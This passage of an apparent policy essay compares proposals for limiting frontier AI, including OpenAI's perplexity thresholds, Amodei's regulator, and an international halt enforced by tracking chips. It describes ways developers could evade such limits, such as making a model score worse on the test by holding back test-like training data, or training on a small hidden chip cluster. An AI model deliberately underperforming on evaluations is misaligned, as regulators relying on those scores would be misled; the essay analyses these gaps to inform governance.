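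Perplexity's main weakness as the basis for a legal limit is that it measures only pretraining. Reasoning in steps makes a model much more capable without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If the industry had adopted GPT-4's score as its limit in 2023, developers could have kept nearly all the progress of the next two and a half years. They would have put more money into reinforcement learning on long tasks. A limit on perplexity alone could therefore push developers toward more autonomous agents.

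Pachocki's remaining caveat is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, because some of any text is unpredictable. As models approach that score, ever smaller improvements will bring larger gains in ability. The range in which he expects the next new abilities is already only 0.02 wide, so a small difference in the choice of test text could decide whether a model was over the limit. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen data is small.

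A developer could stay under a perplexity limit by making its model score worse than it should. For example, it could leave out training data that resembled the test, such as a particular style of code, and add it after the test. A regulator could make this harder by keeping its test texts secret and changing them often. OpenAI also proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations, which is the best way to account for improvements developers make after pretraining. However, the limit would then depend heavily on those other evaluations, and developers would have to agree on them too.

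Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI's proposal doesn't say where the first threshold should be, who would check that developers respected it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Altman says developers could work out the standard under the White House Accord, but that wouldn't create a penalty for breaking it. Amodei would give a government agency the power to block models, but he names no threshold values. A law could use OpenAI's measure as one of several tests and have Amodei's proposed agency enforce them.

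Even before anyone sets a limit, it is hard to get rivals to publish their scores. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic hasn't published its own and prefers tests of particular abilities, but he complains that it hasn't named a concrete alternative. He also suggests an innocent explanation, which is that companies that have just listed their shares must be careful about what they disclose. For Anthropic that period lasts until 14 December, and investors could also sue over a figure missing from its prospectus.

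### A halt enforced through chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting all work on superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think this could take decades. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither, and people could keep using existing AI.

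The limit is low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so the agreement would have forbidden it. AlphaFold would have needed no approval, because it was about 50 times below the level at which monitoring begins. That figure is based on Aguirre's comparison of AlphaFold with GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took about 2 × 10^25 operations. Nobody would have to prove that a system this small was narrow.

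A developer could train just below the limit and improve its methods until the result was dangerous. Scher and colleagues accept that models trained with 10^24 operations will become more capable over time. They would therefore restrict the research that would make this possible and let governments change the thresholds. The research restrictions are the most intrusive part of the plan, because officials would have to judge which ideas in machine learning lead toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues compare them to existing restrictions on nuclear and chemical weapons research and say they would keep them as narrow as possible.

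Governments would enforce the limits by finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones and inspecting how owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 16 would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 operations and about four years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster that small would be of little use for training a large model, but about 390 chips, costing only about $12 million, could finish a run of 10^24 operations in 60 days. Inspectors would therefore have to find groups of chips much smaller than the data centres where companies train frontier models today.

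Scher and colleagues take seriously the danger that work would move abroad, and estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next country might need only a couple of years to catch up. They propose offering other countries security and access to AI for joining, and sanctioning those that refuse. They also list the plan's drawbacks, including useful AI that nobody would build, the loss of the American lead, and the risk that inspectors would leak secrets. They concede that the political will for the plan doesn't exist.

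Amodei thinks a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, although he wrote in June that the most powerful systems might one day need rules closer to those for nuclear materials. His November plan also conflicts with a halt in practice, because he wants to keep chips from China to preserve an American lead, while a halt would require China's cooperation and give up that lead.

### Delay, permission or removal

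| Law or proposal | What triggers it | Decisions it reaches | What failing costs | What it makes relatively cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general models | Sale in the EU, with stricter duties above 10^25 operations | Mostly release | Up to 3% of yearly revenue, or loss of the EU market | Products that adapt someone else's model, and narrow models outside high-risk uses |
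| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, with the main duties above $500 million in revenue | Release and, through reports, internal use | Up to $1 million per violation | Almost nothing |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as California's | Much the same as California's | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Almost nothing |
| White House Accord | A company's signature | Whatever the company agrees to | No legal penalty | Nothing |
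| Amodei's five principles | Training, using or releasing a frontier model | All three | A regulator can block the model | General models with strong safeguards |
| OpenAI's thresholds | An agreed perplexity score and other tests | Mostly training | Not specified | Improvements after pretraining, and research on monitoring |
| International halt | 10^22 operations for approval, 10^24 for the ban | Training and some research | The run is illegal, and countries outside the agreement may face sanctions | Existing models and small new ones |

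Illinois's SB 315 belongs with the California and New York laws, as a duty to disclose.

A company could still aim for superintelligence under Amodei's speed limit. Suppose it discounts future income at 20 per cent a year, so that $1.20 next year is worth $1 to it today. A single 90-day wait would reduce the present value of superintelligence by about 4 per cent. If the company needed six more generations of models and lost the full 90 days each time, the total delay of about 18 months would reduce that value by 24 per cent. In the two-firm game, the lone racer's payoff would fall from 34 to about 26, still far more than the 10 it would get from tools. Its rivals would have to wait too, so it wouldn't fall behind.

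A 20-year halt would reduce the same payoff by 97 per cent, to less than 1. Under a rule that covered only sales, the company could still profit from using the model internally, but a halt would make it illegal to train the model at all. The company might keep some researchers and chips for when the halt ended, but it would need another business until then.

The capability thresholds that Amodei and OpenAI propose would let a developer proceed as soon as it had the required safeguards, with no fixed waiting period. But if monitoring proved so difficult that nobody met the first milestone for 20 years, the threshold would, if enforced, have the same effect as a halt.

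Even a halt wouldn't move all the money to narrow systems, because the general models already on sale would remain. A law firm could keep using the version of Claude it had when the halt began, so a new narrow system for lawyers would have to be better or cheaper. Anthropic could use its chips to serve more customers and improve the software around its existing models. Narrow systems would gain most where general models are weak and training takes little computing power, as with predicting protein structures. In those fields, a company could train a new model without permission, and its larger rivals could no longer make it obsolete by releasing a new general model.
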